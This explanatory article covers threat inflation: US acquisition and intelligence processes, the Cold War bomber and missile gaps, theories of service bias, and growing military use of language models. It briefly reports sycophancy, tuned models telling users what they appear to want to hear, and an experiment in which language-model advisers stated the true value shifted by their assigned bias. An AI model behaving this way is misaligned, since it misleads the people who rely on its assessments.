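# Threat inflation by military organizations and in AI-generated threat assessments

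## What a threat assessment is, what depends on it, and where AI is used

A threat assessment is a judgment of what an adversary can do, may do or will have in future, written for people who decide on policy, forces or operations. Threat inflation is reporting a threat as greater than the available evidence supports, in a way that serves someone's interest, whether or not anyone intends it. The best-known examples date from the Cold War, when US Air Force intelligence credited the Soviet Union with bombers and missiles it never built. Armed services can benefit from such reports because a stronger enemy helps them justify more weapons. But intelligence agencies have also underestimated enemies, and scholars disagree about what caused the overestimates. Some blame the services' interests, some blame thin evidence and caution, and others blame political leaders and outside advocates. Military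 and intelligence staff now also use language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to summarize reports and draft assessments.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.86, Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) defines a threat as an adversary's intention and capability to act against US interests, including "potential strengths" that could reduce the effectiveness of American forces or equipment. Analysts can observe some capabilities directly, such as by counting missile launchers in a satellite photograph, but they have to infer intentions and, to an even greater degree, potential strengths.

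### From raw reports to a budget line

For example, Lieutenant General James Adams judged in 2026 that China had probably passed 600 operational nuclear warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Adams, a Marine, directs the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main agency for assessing foreign militaries. He gave the estimate in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing*, a written statement to a House subcommittee.

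Analysts build a figure of this kind from satellite images of silos and factories, intercepted communications, reports from human sources, and calculations of how much bomb material the reactors could have made. They combine this evidence using assumptions, for instance about how many warheads each missile carries. The CIA, the DIA and the service intelligence branches, such as Air Force Intelligence, can each do this and reach different totals.

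When senior officials want a single answer, the National Intelligence Council can prepare a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. The Council is a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence. A drafter circulates a text, agency representatives argue over it line by line, and the agency heads approve the result. An agency that disagrees can record a dissent. Most estimates stay secret, but the agencies also publish a joint survey each year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) names the president, the cabinet, policymakers and service members as its readers.

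Suppose the Pentagon then plans an interceptor against the missiles that would carry those warheads. The 2020 instruction requires the program's managers to describe the threat in the acquisition strategy, the comparison of alternatives, the requirements document and the test plan. They must look at least ten years past the date when the first units can use the weapon. For an interceptor due in 2034, that means Chinese missiles in 2044, fourteen years after the last year for which Adams gave a warhead number. The request to industry must then turn the comparison into engineering specifications that "exceed threat parameters."

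Both rules are reasonable, because weapons stay in use for decades and one that only matches today's enemy may be out of date by the time it enters service. But they require the most foresight where evidence is scarcest, and under them a higher threat estimate leads directly to a more demanding specification.

A major program also needs its own threat report, now called the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report. According to the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021), work on it begins with a steering group that includes the program office, intelligence producers, testers and the program's own intelligence analyst. The people building the weapon therefore help decide which threats matter to it. This seems hard to avoid, because the engineers know best which enemy capability would defeat their design.

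The DIA validates the report for the top category of programs, in which the Office of the Secretary of Defense keeps the main decisions. For all other programs, including major ones that a service oversees itself, the service or other component validates the report, according to the procurement reference site AcqNotes. In those cases, the same service can want the weapon, run the program and validate the report on the threat the weapon is meant to counter.

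The steering group also reviews thresholds called critical intelligence parameters. For the interceptor, one might be the speed above which an incoming missile would get through. If intelligence later puts the enemy past the threshold, the program manager must call a board to decide on a response. The Department of Defense guidebook lists revised requirements, upgrades or possibly a new program as responses. Officials are supposed to plan and fund the remedy before the enemy reaches the threshold, so a forecast can affect spending years before anyone has seen the missile.

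The Pentagon replaced its joint requirements system on January 15, 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Under the old system, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3312.01B* (2010) set out how the DIA validated the threat intelligence behind requirements documents. The change log, which runs to April 2026, lists no successor to the 2020 instruction on intelligence. Bertuca (2026) reported in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the new system gives the services more authority and ties requirements more directly to funding. Both changes strengthen the link between a service's view of its enemy and the service's budget.

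In the last step, the service adds the interceptor to its spending plan, the Defense Secretary's office and the White House include the plan in the president's budget request, and Congress decides whether to pay for it. Adams gave the warhead figures at a hearing on the fiscal 2027 request. Presenting them there is not evidence of exaggeration, since legislators need to hear what forces are for before voting on them. Adams also reported figures that do not help the case for more money. China's stock of ground-launched cruise missiles had fallen from 400 to 300 in a year, and its stocks of short-range, medium-range and intercontinental ballistic missiles had not grown.

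### Wrong, worst-case and inflated estimates

Whether an estimate is inflated depends on how well it fits the evidence the agency had when writing it, which outsiders usually cannot see. If China has 800 operational warheads in 2030, the DIA's forecast of more than 1,000 will have been wrong, but that alone would not show that the DIA inflated it. The evidence in 2026 may have pointed to 1,000, and Beijing may have changed its plans afterwards. An agency that writes 1,000 when its evidence supports 800, and gains by the higher figure, has inflated the estimate even if China later speeds up and reaches 1,000.

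A worst-case estimate describes the most an adversary could do rather than what it will most likely do. Designers and war planners need such estimates. If analysts write that China will most likely have 1,000 warheads, and could have 1,500 (an invented number) if every plant ran at full capacity, they have not inflated the threat. Inflation occurs when people repeat the 1,500 without the condition. For example, a briefer might cut the condition from a slide to save space, a requirements writer might copy the slide, and a witness might then tell Congress that China is heading for 1,500 warheads.

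Nobody in that chain had to lie. Inflation can also build up through small margins of safety. If four offices each add 10 percent to the estimate they receive, 1,000 becomes about 1,460, and each office can defend its own increase. A reviewer can also inflate the overall picture by sending low estimates back for more evidence and letting high ones through, even though every sentence in the surviving reports may be true. The same habits can lead an organization to understate a threat when a large one would be inconvenient, which is one reason a list of past overestimates cannot settle the argument about causes.

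### Misses, false alarms and calibration

Analysts can fail to report a real threat, which is a miss, or report one that does not exist, which is a false alarm. Suppose they have 1,000 suspicious sites to check for hidden missile launchers, and 20 of the sites contain one. The base rate is then 2 percent, which is the chance that a site contains a launcher before anyone looks at the evidence on it. Screening software flags 90 percent of the sites with launchers and 10 percent of the 980 empty ones. A more sensitive setting would flag 95 percent of the sites with launchers and 20 percent of the empty ones.

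| Setting | Real sites flagged | Misses | False alarms | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 18 | 2 | 98 | 16% |
| Sensitive | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |

Most of the flags raised by software that catches nine launchers in ten are wrong, because empty sites far outnumber real ones. The sensitive setting finds one more launcher but raises 98 more false alarms. That trade is probably worthwhile if a flag means an analyst spends an afternoon checking the site, but probably not if it leads to an air strike.

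Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30 percent of events given a 30 percent probability should occur. Without other evidence, a calibrated report on a site flagged at the normal setting would give it a 16 percent chance of holding a launcher. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standard for US agencies, ties "probably" to a range of 55 to 80 percent, so an analyst who writes that the site "probably" holds a launcher overstates the chance more than threefold, even at the bottom of that range. A commander who is especially worried about missing a launcher can reasonably ask for the sensitive setting, which doesn't inflate the threat as long as the reports then give a 9 percent chance.

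### How a language model is trained, and where a customer's aims can enter

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a dependable assistant. Developers then tune it, which means training it further toward a chosen goal with examples, scores or users' ratings. They train it on answers they regard as good, then have people or other software score its attempts, and adjust the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common. The model comes to produce what the scorers reward, which may differ from what is true. One known side effect is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they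 appear to want to hear. Once in use, the model works from the operator's standing instructions and any documents a search tool supplies.

A military customer can influence most of these stages. It can supply its own past assessments as training text, including any slant they have. It can choose the officers who rate the answers, and raters from a missile-defense command may well reward different drafts than raters from the State Department would. It writes the standing instructions, fills the document library and sets the threshold for an alert. It also decides which tests a model must pass before purchase, and vendors will tune for those tests. Even if no one asks for alarming answers, a preference for thoroughness, or for drafts that senior readers accept without changes, could tilt the output toward overstating or understating threats.

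The Pentagon has made public some of what it wants from its AI models. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy as a memorandum from the secretary. It bans models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers, and orders officials to develop benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days as a primary criterion for purchases. Contracts must allow "any lawful use." New models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release, which is also a primary purchasing criterion. Officials are to decide future funding for AI systems mainly by metrics of usage and "mission impact."

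If those benchmarks tested objectivity by checking forecasts against later events, they would reward calibration and penalize vendors for exaggerating. The memorandum does not call for such a check. Its explicit measures concern speed, use and effect, and it states that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment." A high usage score would not show whether analysts use a drafting tool because they find it accurate or because it quickly gives them what their superiors like to read.

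Open Arsenal, one of the strategy's seven lead projects, is meant to speed up the development of new American capabilities from technical intelligence, the study of foreign weapons and equipment. Its aim is "turning intel into weapons in hours not years." That speed is attractive for a force that faces a new type of drone every month, but the years in the old process also gave other agencies, testers and Congress time to question the threat.

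Progress on the project is hard to judge from outside. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, note that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of the lead projects and has not said where those projects stand. They also describe a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 that made assurance (ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars but did not assign it to an office or direct money to it.

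### AI in military intelligence in late 2026

In April 2024 the Alan Turing Institute was still making the case, in a report for two British intelligence bodies, that analysts should adopt AI tools. By the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command was using Anthropic's model Claude within Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines imagery and other data to find and rank targets. Kane and Chaudhry put the output at roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors it admits to its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

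Official accounts of Maven need careful reading. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a conference that US forces had been hitting more than 1,000 targets a day, "I mean 13,000 in 38 days." The second figure averages about 340 a day, which is still some 25 times the 13 or 14 that Stanley gave as the textbook rate for a fire-support cell.

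American military doctrine treats both finding targets and judging what an enemy will have in 2044 as intelligence, but they are different jobs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the doctrine's intelligence tasks, including analyzing an adversary's target systems, warning of changes and assessing damage after a strike. Errors in a target list may come to light within days, while a bad forecast can guide purchases for a decade before it can be checked against events.

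The agencies that write the longer-range judgments are also adopting AI. The DIA, which validates threat reports for the top category of weapons programs, is building an agency-wide AI platform with a gateway called ChatDIA, and is connecting older datasets to it. Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney told the same conference that analysts would one day build their own AI agents, AFCEA reported. The Department of Defense guidebook of 2021 had already advised analysts to tag their threat reports in machine-readable form, partly so that AI could later take over labor-intensive processing. The guidebook also lets a program's analysts write unvalidated, tailored threat reports when no formal report is available in time. Language models most easily produce short documents compiled from existing intelligence, so AI drafting may first enter procurement through these reports.

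Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, said in 2025 that the agency was sending out some standardized products that no human hand had touched. Randy Nixon, then head of the CIA's open-source division, described in 2023 a chatbot-style assistant that would summarize public material for analysts and show them the original sources. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays an account of a false AI-assisted report that almost led US forces to board a Chinese vessel.

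China's military is working on the same tools. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* draws on Chinese military journals, patent applications and purchasing records. In June 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Science and other institutes described a model for open-source military intelligence that they had adapted from Meta's Llama 13B. That December, a state-owned defense institute applied to patent a method for training a military model on every main type of intelligence, from agents' reports to intercepted signals. A defense contractor says it has supplied the military with an open-source intelligence model based on DeepSeek. These documents are better evidence of interest and design than of daily use. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence itself, warns that the developers and sellers of such tools have reason to exaggerate how well the tools work.

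Some Chinese military researchers have written that current models invent too much to be used directly on open sources, and others that the limits of ChatGPT-like systems could have catastrophic results in command and control. Recorded Future warns that if developers tune models to Communist Party ideology, or train them on biased analysis, the models may pass that bias on to the officers who rely on them.

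## The bomber gap and the missile gap

The Cold War overestimates of Soviet bombers and missiles date from 1955 to 1961. Many of the estimates are now public, and historians agree on the main numbers.

### Counting bombers in Moscow

On July 13, 1955, American air attachés watched ten of the new Soviet Bison heavy bombers fly over Moscow's Aviation Day display, then nine more, then another nine. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume on the missile gap, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan on what followed. Air Force Intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as the 28 on show, and therefore that their factory was working much faster than anyone had thought. Kaplan reports that analysts speculated years later that the same planes had circled round and passed the stand again, but that nobody has confirmed this. Michael Krepon's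 *The Bomber Gap* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) presents a version of this popular story as fact, with ten bombers passing six times.

The display seemed to confirm an estimate that analysts had already made without measuring how many bombers the Soviets were actually building. The Soviets built every Bison at the Fili plant in Moscow, where Americans could see and hear the new planes take off. Analysts worked out the plant's floor space from German wartime aerial photographs, then inferred how many bombers an efficient manager could produce there. They raised the figure over time along a "learning curve," the rate at which American aircraft makers had sped up with practice. They assumed two shifts of workers and, before long, a second plant. They also assumed that the Soviets wanted to strike a long list of American targets, which by US calculations would take about 500 bombers.

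Raymond Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, puts the projections made from 1955 to 1957 at 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. Kaplan gives 500 for the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate. The Soviet Union never fielded more than about 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers.

The agencies also expected the Soviets to acquire a large tanker fleet, because refueling in flight would bring more of North America within reach of their many medium bombers. In 1954 the agencies forecast 850 tankers by 1959, although the Soviet air force had no experience of aerial refueling. In 1956 they still forecast 350 to 400 by 1960 or 1961, but the Soviets acquired about 70.

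These numbers soon reached Congress. At Senate hearings in 1956, General Curtis LeMay testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger than the United States from 1958 on.

### Tail numbers and the U-2

The CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections, since military analysis was the services' job. But a group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor had access to the bomber data because they were estimating Soviet military spending. They knew Soviet factory markings well. In photographs the attachés had taken near the Fili plant, they found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force believed the plant built Bisons in batches of ten, so half of every batch appeared to be missing.

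The other planes were probably missing from the attachés' photographs because the plant had never built them. A separate marking showed when the plant had made each bomber, and about as much time had passed between numbers 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31, so the plant would hardly have had time to build numbers 25 through 30. Proctor's group concluded that the plant was working in batches of five, at about half the rate in the official estimate. If so, it was not running two shifts, and the Soviets may have flown every Bison they owned on Aviation Day.

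Air Force Intelligence replied that the sample was too small to outweigh the floor space, the air display and the general view of Soviet intentions. That was a reasonable objection to the tail numbers alone, but from 1956 the CIA also had photographs from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, including some of Soviet aircraft plants. According to Garthoff, the CIA's detailed study of those plants, along with other technical intelligence, had deflated the bomber gap by 1958.

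### Sputnik, the Gaither report and the figure of 500

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On October 4 it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

In estimates from 1954 to March 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which turned out to be close. In December 1957 they moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA briefing paper *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

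The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate issued the same month, judged that Moscow would seek a "substantial" missile force as rapidly as possible and might already be running a crash program. It defined "substantial" as 500 missiles with trained units at completed launch sites, a definition it acknowledged was arbitrary. According to Garthoff, it projected 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961. The Soviet Union actually had four in 1961. Kaplan contends that Air Force Intelligence had simply carried the 500 over from the bomber projections.

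President Eisenhower had meanwhile received an alarming report from a committee chaired by Rowan Gaither. He had asked the committee for a second opinion on how to get earlier warning of a Soviet attack and protect civilians from it. The secret report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, is dated November 7, 1957, and public discussion of it began soon afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The committee warned that a surprise attack could catch the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the main American nuclear force, on their airfields.

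This warning made even modest missile forecasts frightening. An annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) later calculated that roughly 100 launchers would give Soviet planners moderate assurance of severely damaging the command's operational air bases. By that standard, even if an estimate were cut from 500 launchers to 100, the threat would still be grave.

### Two readings of one pause in testing

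American analysts could follow Soviet missile tests from radar stations and other listening posts, including a large radar in Turkey. By August 1958, a year after the first launch, the CIA had counted only six firings at intercontinental range and none for some time, though the Soviets were still testing many shorter-range missiles. Garthoff describes a long hiatus in ICBM tests that ran into 1959.

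Air Force Intelligence took the pause in Soviet missile testing as a sign that the missile worked. If the Soviets had no problems left to solve and wanted hundreds of missiles quickly, factories would by then be producing them and crews would be moving them to launch sites. CIA, Army and Navy analysts leaned towards the view that engineers had found a fault and needed time to fix it, which would leave the Soviets with few usable missiles for some time. The launch record fitted both explanations, so an analyst's choice between them depended on what he already believed about the missile and about Soviet intentions.

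Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, thought the count of Soviet tests must be wrong. In Convair's experience, a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was operational. Six tests were too few to support the forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, so Lanphier told Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, that Dulles's staff were missing launches. An interagency committee searched for the missing tests and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of medium-range missiles. Lanphier was right that six tests were too few, but this was a reason to doubt the forecast rather than the test record.

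CIA analysts reached that conclusion slowly, because they could not say how long a pause in testing had to last before it was significant. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been 15. It now judged the program "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962.

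The two readings did imply different activity on the ground. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated that a 500-missile program would need as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories, and the CIA found no trace of such an effort. The Air Force answered that U-2 pilots had photographed only part of the country. In the spring of 1960, an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch areas. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others as possible and none as probable.

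Only in 1961 did the agencies generally accept that the pause had been a sign of unsolved problems.

### "Could deploy" and "will deploy"

The early Soviet missile figures were upper limits on what the Soviet Union could build, while the American figures were planned deliveries. By Kaplan's account, Washington had scheduled 65 Atlas missiles for 1961. Subtracting that number from the Soviet upper limit of 500 gave a gap of 435 missiles. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified in 1959 only that the Soviets "could have" a three-to-one lead, but public debate tended to omit that qualification. The estimators had added to the confusion in 1957 by writing that Moscow would seek its 500 missiles as rapidly as possible, which made the upper limit sound like a Soviet plan.

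In January 1960 the new defense secretary, Thomas Gates, told a House committee that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability." The intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets would probably do, and on that basis Gates saw no missile gap. Senator Lyndon Johnson asked why the administration had changed the basis for its estimates. Dulles replied at a Senate hearing on January 29 that this change was only part of the explanation, because better evidence had also given analysts a better understanding of Soviet decisions.

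The estimate that Dulles drew on came out in February, and the Office of the Historian has since published it as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers in mid-1961, and 175 to 270 operational missiles in all. They had begun to treat launchers as the main measure because only missiles on launchers could be fired in a first salvo. They rejected the old figure because they calculated that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 would take a crash program, and they saw no indication of one.

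Separating the probable from the possible removed a confusion but did little to make the estimates more accurate. The Soviets had four launchers in mid-1961, and even the low end of the "probable" range was 35 times that number.

Not everyone thought the change was an improvement. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence director, objected in June 1961 that an estimate that left out the largest possible Soviet force "renders a disservice to the policymaker." Because the evidence was so thin, he argued, leaders needed to know what they could not rule out. He gave 75 to 125 launchers as the probable force and 200 as the possible one, and said that 200 was much less likely than 100. Readers of a forecast in this form would have been unlikely to confuse the two figures.

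### The estimates side by side

The table shows what the agencies expected from 1957 to 1961. The later figures come from declassified estimates, including the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, issued in August 1960. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The numbers are for launchers, except in the 1957 estimate, where they are for missiles. A dash means the services gave no separate figure.

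| Date of estimate | Forecast for | Joint or CIA figure | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1961 | up to 500 | – | – | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 | 4 |
| February 1960 | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | – | 91 |
| August 1960 | mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" | 4 |
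| June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | mid-1966 | – | 1,450 | – | 1,450 only in 1971 |
| September 1961 | mid-1961 (Air Force) or current | 10–25 | about 50 | – | 4 |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | – | 91 |

In February 1960 the Air Force's forecast of Soviet missiles for the following year fell within the joint range. Its longer-term forecast differed from the others because it believed that Moscow would keep building until it had the decisive military superiority it wanted. From August 1960 on, the Army and Navy forecasts were the closest to the actual number, but they were also too high until the two services put the number at "a few."

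By June 1961, the agencies had examined about 100 areas and thought that roughly a dozen might contain a launch site. In that month's annex, Army and Navy analysts argued that any substantial construction program would have been detected, so the near absence of evidence was a sign that the Soviets had deployed few missiles, if any. The Air Force attributed this near absence to extreme Soviet secrecy. It claimed reasonably good evidence for six deployment areas and had about 20 more under study. If some of these proved wrong, it added, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them." Ruling out any particular site therefore could not refute the Air Force's argument, and only a search of most of the country could settle it.

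### What the satellites found

U-2 flights could not carry out such a search. Only 24 flew over the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower had suspended them for 16 months at the height of the controversy. The overflights ended after Soviet forces shot down Francis Gary Powers on May 1, 1960, on a flight whose planned route included suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya.

In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned film with more usable coverage of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp, but the satellites could cover the areas where the Air Force said missiles might be hidden. Interpreters identified two missile complexes in photographs taken in June and July 1961 and found none at many other suspected sites.

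Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the CIA and the British, had already told them in the spring of 1961 that the great missile program was practically nonexistent. His report was not conclusive on its own, but it agreed with the photographs.

On September 21, 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961) cut the agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The agencies now had good coverage of more than half of the regions where deployment was most likely. The first Soviet ICBM was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas, depended on railways and used liquid fuel that crews could not store in it. The agencies concluded that, because of these drawbacks, Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better design.

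Some of the strongest earlier evidence had pointed to sites that were never completed. As late as June 1961, most of the agencies believed that missiles had been operational at Plesetsk and Polyarnyy Ural since about January 1960. The Soviets did finish a complex at Plesetsk, but according to a CIA history in Bird and Bird's volume, they had abandoned work at Polyarnyy Ural in 1959.

The Air Force dissented again in September, estimating about 50 launchers for mid-1961. The Soviet force then grew as the newer missiles arrived. The CIA's history gives 91 launchers in mid-1963, and Garthoff has the force levelling off at 209 in 1963 to 1965, which suggests it reached that level after mid-1963. In June 1961 the Air Force had forecast 1,150 launchers for mid-1965, more than five times Garthoff's figure.

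The same agencies were badly underestimating the weapons that threatened Europe and Asia. They expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft by 1958, but by 1960 it was more than twice that size. In February 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviets eventually built 709. The agencies had therefore misjudged where the Soviet Union was putting its effort as well as how much it was building.

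### Khrushchev's bluff and what the United States bought

Soviet leaders encouraged the overestimate. Nikita Khrushchev announced on February 5, 1959, that his country had organized mass production of intercontinental missiles. He also boasted that its factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In June 1959, a CIA paper on his statements accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

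American analysts were only partly deceived. They observed in the main text of the CIA's June 1961 estimate that Soviet leaders had begun to exploit their missile force politically before they had one. They also cited, in the annex, a secret report that senior Soviet officers dismissed claims of hundreds of missiles as "idle talk" for the present. But the officers expected the force to exist eventually, and the analysts kept their forecast of several hundred launchers.

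The bluff helped bring about a large American buildup. Bird and Bird report that Sputnik and the Soviet missile test led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programs at once, along with new spending on science education. As the Gaither committee had urged, the Air Force dispersed its bombers among more bases and began keeping some in the air on alert, but it resisted putting them in hardened shelters. Two new missiles were meant to survive a surprise attack. Each missile submarine carried 16 of the Navy's Polaris missiles, and the Air Force kept its Minuteman missiles in hardened underground silos.

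The United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed missile gap. Its first Atlas missiles became operational in September 1959. John F. Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap in 1960, learned within months of taking office that it did not exist. The buildup continued, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

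## The view that services exaggerate threats that justify their programs

The US Air Force usually gave the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles, and it later acquired a large missile force. Some scholars think the two facts are connected because an armed service wants money, control over its own affairs and the kind of mission it has trained for, so it tends to overstate the threats that make its preferred weapons look necessary. Its officers may believe what they report.

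### What a service gains from a large enemy

In the 1980s the political scientists Barry Posen, Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera used this kind of reasoning to explain why military organizations tend to prefer offensive plans. They drew mainly on Europe before the two world wars. An offensive plan calls for bigger forces and lets a general staff choose when and where to fight, with less interference from civilians. A government is more likely to pay for such a plan if it expects a war, so officers have a motive to describe a neighboring country as hostile and close to attacking.

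Benjamin Friedman, in a chapter published by the Cato Institute, applies the argument to the United States. In his account, a military organization forms around a few tasks. The people who do the most important task rise to the top, promote others like themselves and teach recruits that the task matters. They then look for threats that require it, and for a new enemy if an old one fades. Friedman expects this tendency to be strongest in a large service with a single main mission, such as the Air Force. He also expects services to neglect threats that would force them to change how they fight. The Coast Guard, for example, might hesitate to emphasize the threat of terrorism if counterterrorism pulled it away from patrolling harbors.

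Alain Enthoven, an economist, reviewed weapons programs for Defense Secretary Robert McNamara in the 1960s. In *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, a mid-1980s interview in American Heritage, he recalled that the Air Force wanted the B-70 bomber because its leaders had spent their careers building bombers that flew higher, faster and farther. He thought generals were no worse than doctors or professors, who also favor the methods they trained in. But he added that some people saw overestimating the enemy as "a way of getting more forces."

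Outsiders have trouble correcting a service's estimate because few of them can afford satellites and listening posts, much of the evidence is secret, and few civilians like to contradict officers about war. They also have little to gain by trying, since an unneeded bomber costs each taxpayer a few dollars but is worth a great deal to the service that flies it. Friedman sees the CIA as a partial check because its mission is to be accurate. But he expects it to lean towards the military view, because military analysts may persuade it, it may not want to dissent alone, and it works for presidents who also listen to the services. The CIA did at first defer to the Air Force over Soviet bombers, though it had few military analysts of its own at the time.

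### A model of advice from an interested expert

The economics paper *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel 1982) models how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser who has a stake in the decision. The adviser knows the facts and sends a message to the decision-maker, who cannot check it before deciding what to do. The message affects the adviser only through that decision.

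Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, set out a simple version and suggest spending agencies as an example of the expert. Suppose the true threat, t, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The listener wants a response, a, that matches the threat, and loses (a − t)² for missing it. The expert always wants a response that is higher by b, the expert's bias, and so loses (a − t − b)².

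Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 500 Soviet missiles and b is 0.05, or 25 missiles. If the listener believed every number, an expert who saw 100 missiles would report 125. A listener who expected this would subtract 25, so the expert would do better to report 150, and the listener would then have to subtract 50. Precise numbers therefore cannot stay believable when both people reason this way.

Rough categories can. When the listener hears a category, the best response is its midpoint. At the boundary between two categories, the expert must have no reason to prefer one to the other, so the response the expert wants there has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Working this through, each category must be 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width L, then N categories have widths L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on. They have to fill the whole scale, which gives

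NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since L must be greater than zero, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. When b is 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so the expert can send at most three distinguishable messages.

| Message | Threat on the 0–1 scale | Missiles | Listener plans for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0 to 67 | 33 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 67 to 233 | 150 |
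| High | 0.47 to 1 | 233 to 500 | 367 |

The alarming message is the vaguest and covers more than half the scale. Its width removes the expert's incentive to misreport the category. An expert who sees 60 missiles would like the listener to plan for 85. If the expert says "low," the listener plans for 33, which is 52 fewer than the expert wants, while "medium" leads the listener to plan for 150, which is 65 more. The expert therefore truthfully says "low" because it brings the listener's plan closer to 85.

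A listener who knows the bias is not misled on average, because each midpoint is the average of the threats that would lead the expert to send that message. But the listener does lose detail. The average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 for someone with no advice, or typical errors of about 63 and 144 missiles. A stronger bias removes more detail. Once b reaches a twelfth of the scale, or about 42 missiles, only two messages are possible, and at a quarter of the scale the expert can convey no information.

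This hurts the expert too. An expert who sees 480 missiles can only say "high," and the listener will plan for 367. Jain and Roy show that both sides would prefer to have more messages available. A service known to be biased may therefore struggle to get a response that matches the threat it reports, even when the report is true.

In the model, a known bias makes advice vague but does not make the listener overspend on average, which is awkward for the view that services inflate threats to get what they want. That view can explain why so many people believed in a missile gap only if listeners did not know the size of the bias, did not allow for it, or shared it. Senators with a bomber plant or an air base in their state might well have shared it.

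Advisers may also be less calculating than the theory assumes. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put eight language models in the expert's role and collected almost 40,000 messages. They told each model the true value, its own bias and how it would be scored. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, rather than giving only a category. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling a model to maximize its own score, or to be honest, made almost no difference. People in earlier laboratory games also often revealed more than the theory predicts.

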